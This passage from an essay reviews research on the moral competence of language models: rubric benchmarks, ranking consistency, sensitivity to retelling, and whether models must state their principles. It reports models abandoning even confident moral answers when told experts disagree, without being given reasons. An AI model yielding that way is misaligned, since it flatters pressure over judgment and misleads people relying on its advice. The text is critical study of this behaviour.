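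Kilov and colleagues plausibly conclude that ready-made dilemmas make models look more competent than they are, but the two experiments differed in more than the irrelevant details. The second used different stories and different human writers, and most of its assessors lived in Britain, whereas most of the first group lived in North America. A cleaner test would give models Ethan's story with and without irrelevant details such as the rain and the train. The human standard was also higher than "non-expert" suggests, because the researchers compared the best of several human answers to each story with each model's first answer. This makes the models' success in the first experiment more impressive and their failure in the second weaker evidence against their competence.

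Professional philosophers did no better than the other humans. Training in ethics may add little to everyday dilemmas like Ethan's. Or the assessors may have been unable to recognise a better answer, in which case they couldn't judge the models reliably either. In the second experiment, an average of 73% of the assessors who saw the same pair of answers agreed on the winner. With about nine assessors per pair, random choices would give an average majority of about 64%, so the assessors' choices weren't purely random, but they weren't very consistent.

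### Checking answers against a list

Philosophers can do some of the assessing in advance. For each dilemma in *MoReBench*, experts wrote 10 to 30 weighted criteria for what a good analysis would include or avoid. One model writes an analysis, and another checks whether that analysis meets each criterion. This method rewards an analysis for its content, whatever verdict it reaches, but the result depends heavily on how the criteria are written.

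Strong models typically earn about 60% to 75% of the available score. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that these scores underestimate the models. Rest had argued that people can recognise considerations they don't mention in Kohlberg's interview, and the same may be true of models. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the philosophers' task of writing the list of criteria, then checked how much of the philosophers' list each model's list covered.

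| Share of the philosophers' criteria met, by weight, in Zhu and Lazar | Model's open-ended analysis | Model's own list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

(Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 date from 2026, though both have successors. The other three are older.)

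The models can list most of the considerations the philosophers had in mind. But the two small Llama models, which are far less capable in general, do this nearly as well as the leading models, and fall well behind on the open-ended task, where they have to turn the considerations into an analysis. If competence includes working out which considerations matter most in a particular case, the open-ended task is the better test of it, even if it also penalises harmless omissions.

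The models also listed 2.26 points that the philosophers had missed for every point that only the philosophers listed. Many of the models' extra points were advice about how to reason, such as separating facts from assumptions, and Zhu and Lazar accept that such advice may not count as a moral consideration. Without the points about framing and uncertainty, the ratio falls to about 1.4.

Their remaining argument is about the criteria. The benchmark's instructions required criteria that most good answers would meet. GPT-5.4 flagged many as too specific, for instance because they combined two demands, and rewrote 44% of the criteria with Gemini 3.1 Pro as a reviewer. With the rewritten criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

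Loosening the criteria makes any test easier, so the rise in scores alone doesn't vindicate the models. Zhu and Lazar make a better point, that the original criteria broke the benchmark's own rules. But after the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2, and the gap had been only about three points before. Such close scores can show that both models know the basics, but they can't show much about how competent either is. As Zhu and Lazar point out, nobody has given the analysis task to people either, so it is unclear whether a score of 70 is good or bad by human standards.

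### Choices that form a ranking

A competent judge should also be consistent. If she thinks cruelty is worse than betrayal, and betrayal worse than desecrating a shrine, she should think cruelty worse than desecration. Such preferences are called *transitive*. If she instead says that desecration is worse than cruelty, no ranking can fit all three judgments, however well she defends each one.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The models read pairs of short descriptions of wrongs and chose the worse wrong in each pair. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty or not causing physical harm. The descriptions fell into six groups, from more to less severe. Each model judged every pair twice, with the options in opposite orders, which made 12 sets of choices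 per model and 60 in all.

Because a model assigns a probability to each possible answer, the researchers could check its answers for several kinds of order. In 36 of the 60 sets, the answers the model favoured across all the pairs fitted a single ranking. It gave those answers a probability of at least 90% in only eight sets. The researchers also tested whether a model might be drawing on several rankings at different times, as one might want from a model that serves people with different values. Only 13 sets fitted that description.

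The models' choices fit a ranking in 36 of 60 sets. Each set compared seven wrongs in 21 pairs, and if a coin toss had decided each choice, only about one set in 416 would fit a ranking. The choices clearly had some structure, but part of it may have come from the layout, since a model that always chose the first option could produce a perfect ranking if the pairs followed a fixed sequence. Swapping the options changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong, but after the swap it ranked physical harm second from the bottom.

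Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, which produced neat rankings for four of the five models, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. An invented example shows how averaging can create order. Its numbers are the probabilities that a model calls the first of two acts worse.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compared with B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
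| B compared with C | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| A compared with C | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

In Set 1, the model tends to call A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. In Set 2, its judgments form the same cycle in reverse. Yet on average, A ranks as worst, followed by B and then C.

It is still reasonable to average over the two orders of the same pair, because this removes a preference for the first option, which has nothing to do with morality. Averaging over different stories is riskier, because it can hide real disagreement between them. Wasson and colleagues did both, so their result doesn't show which one produced the neat rankings. They also recorded the models' answers before any reasoning, and a model that reasons first may be more consistent.

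Even a perfect ranking wouldn't establish competence. A model could consistently rank acts by how long their descriptions are.

### Retelling the story and pushing back

People who ask a model for advice usually tell the story themselves, and they may argue if they don't like the answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 personal conflicts from an internet forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the posts without changing the underlying conflict, then asked four models that are now out of date (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) who was at fault.

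Trivial edits to the posts, such as different weather, changed 7.5% of the models' verdicts. That is little more than noise, since verdicts changed on 4% to 13% of the posts when the models judged the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view, without the forum's usual language, changed 24.3% of verdicts.

A change of narrator can be relevant, though. Most of us trust a stranger's account of a quarrel more than a participant's, because the participant has a motive to leave things out. The models also received slightly different instructions for each kind of narration, and instructions had a large effect on their verdicts. The researchers tested this by changing only how they set the task, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict. Such changes seem morally irrelevant, yet two structured versions of the task produced the same verdict just 67.6% of the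 time.

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, Qwen3 and Mistral, that experts or most people favoured a certain answer, without saying why. Most of these models are old, and none is a current leader. On factual questions, the models corrected 40% of their wrong answers when pushed toward the right one, and gave up 32% of their right answers when pushed toward a wrong one. On moral questions from the ETHICS collection, both figures were about 37%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad.

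Kim and Flanigan's evidence for this is weak, because the models had answered only 50.3% of the moral questions correctly before any pressure, which is what guessing would achieve with two options per question. If a model's answers bear no relation to the answer key, it can't tell whether changing an answer would make it correct. The low score is odd, since the leading models in Machidon's study agreed with the majority human verdict on almost nine in ten ETHICS cases. Those models were newer, but the way Kim and Flanigan turned the cases into two-option questions may also have contributed to the difference.

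Another of their results doesn't depend on the answer key in the same way. Even where a model had given the keyed answer with more than 90% confidence, misleading pressure changed 41% of its moral answers and 19% of its factual ones. The models yielded more to both kinds of pressure when asked to reason step by step, and less when told to think independently. So these models readily changed confident moral judgements when someone cited authority without offering a reason. The effect ranged from about 10% for Llama 3.1 70B to 68% for GPT-4o mini under strong pressure, so it may not hold for newer models.

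### Must a competent agent be able to state its principles?

A model that judges well but can't say why could in principle pass all these tests. Philosophers disagree about whether such a model would lack anything.

Snoswell and colleagues want an artificial agent to be reasonable in the way we expect of each other, which includes justifying its verdicts with adequate reasons on which it actually based them. Suppose a model recommends giving a kidney to one patient rather than another. The second patient's family can ask why, and "it is usually right" is not an adequate answer. Snoswell and colleagues follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in holding that people who disagree show respect by justifying themselves to one another. A stated reason also lets others correct a mistake. If the model explains that the second patient has nobody to look after him at home, his daughter can point out that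 she lives with him. Someone who knows an agent's principles can also predict what it will do in other cases, which makes the agent easier to cooperate with.

The case against requiring an agent to state its moral principles starts from people who judge well without a theory. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while sincerely believing that he is doing wrong. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly has argued that Huck deserves moral credit because he responds to Jim's humanity, even though the principle he would state is terrible. Few of us would prefer someone who speaks beautifully about freedom but turns Jim in. On this view, moral competence means reliably responding to the right considerations, and talking about them is a separate skill.

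That seems right about what makes a judgement good, but it helps less with recognising a good judge, because measuring reliability requires knowing the right answers. We know them in easy cases, such as whether to help a slave escape. In hard cases reasonable people disagree, and we have no established answers to check an agent's verdicts against. We then have to look at how the agent supports its verdict, or at least at which considerations influence it.

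Another objection is that most people don't meet this requirement themselves. Only about a third of the justifications in Cushman's intention pairs accounted for the person's own verdicts, yet nobody concludes that the other participants shouldn't serve on juries or raise children. It is therefore unfair to hold an inability to state principles against a model.

The usual reply is that we trust people who can't explain their moral judgements because of what we share with them. A nurse who can't say why a patient's consent seemed forced has been pressured herself, grew up being praised and blamed by others, and will have to live with what she decides. We can guess many of her judgements from a few because we know roughly how people like her go wrong. A model's mistakes are much harder to predict. It may give excellent advice about the same patient but reverse it when asked for the explanation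 first, which we wouldn't expect the nurse to do.

This reply justifies asking for more evidence from a model than from the nurse, but it doesn't show that the evidence must be a statement of principles. A model can easily state a principle, and the statement is useful only once someone has checked it against the model's verdicts. Researchers could also vary the cases to find out what changes those verdicts, without asking the model to state any principles. Knowing this would make its conduct easier to predict and help its developers correct it.

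It wouldn't give the patient's family an answer, but perhaps the model doesn't have to. The hospital chose to use the model, and its doctors could act on a recommendation only when they find reasons for it that they are prepared to defend. The doctors and hospital would then be answerable for the decision, and the model would only need to judge well enough to be worth consulting. This arrangement fails when a model acts alone and too fast for anyone to review its decisions. Nobody else has considered the reasons beforehand, so if the model can't accurately explain its own reasons, nobody can explain the decision to the people it affects.
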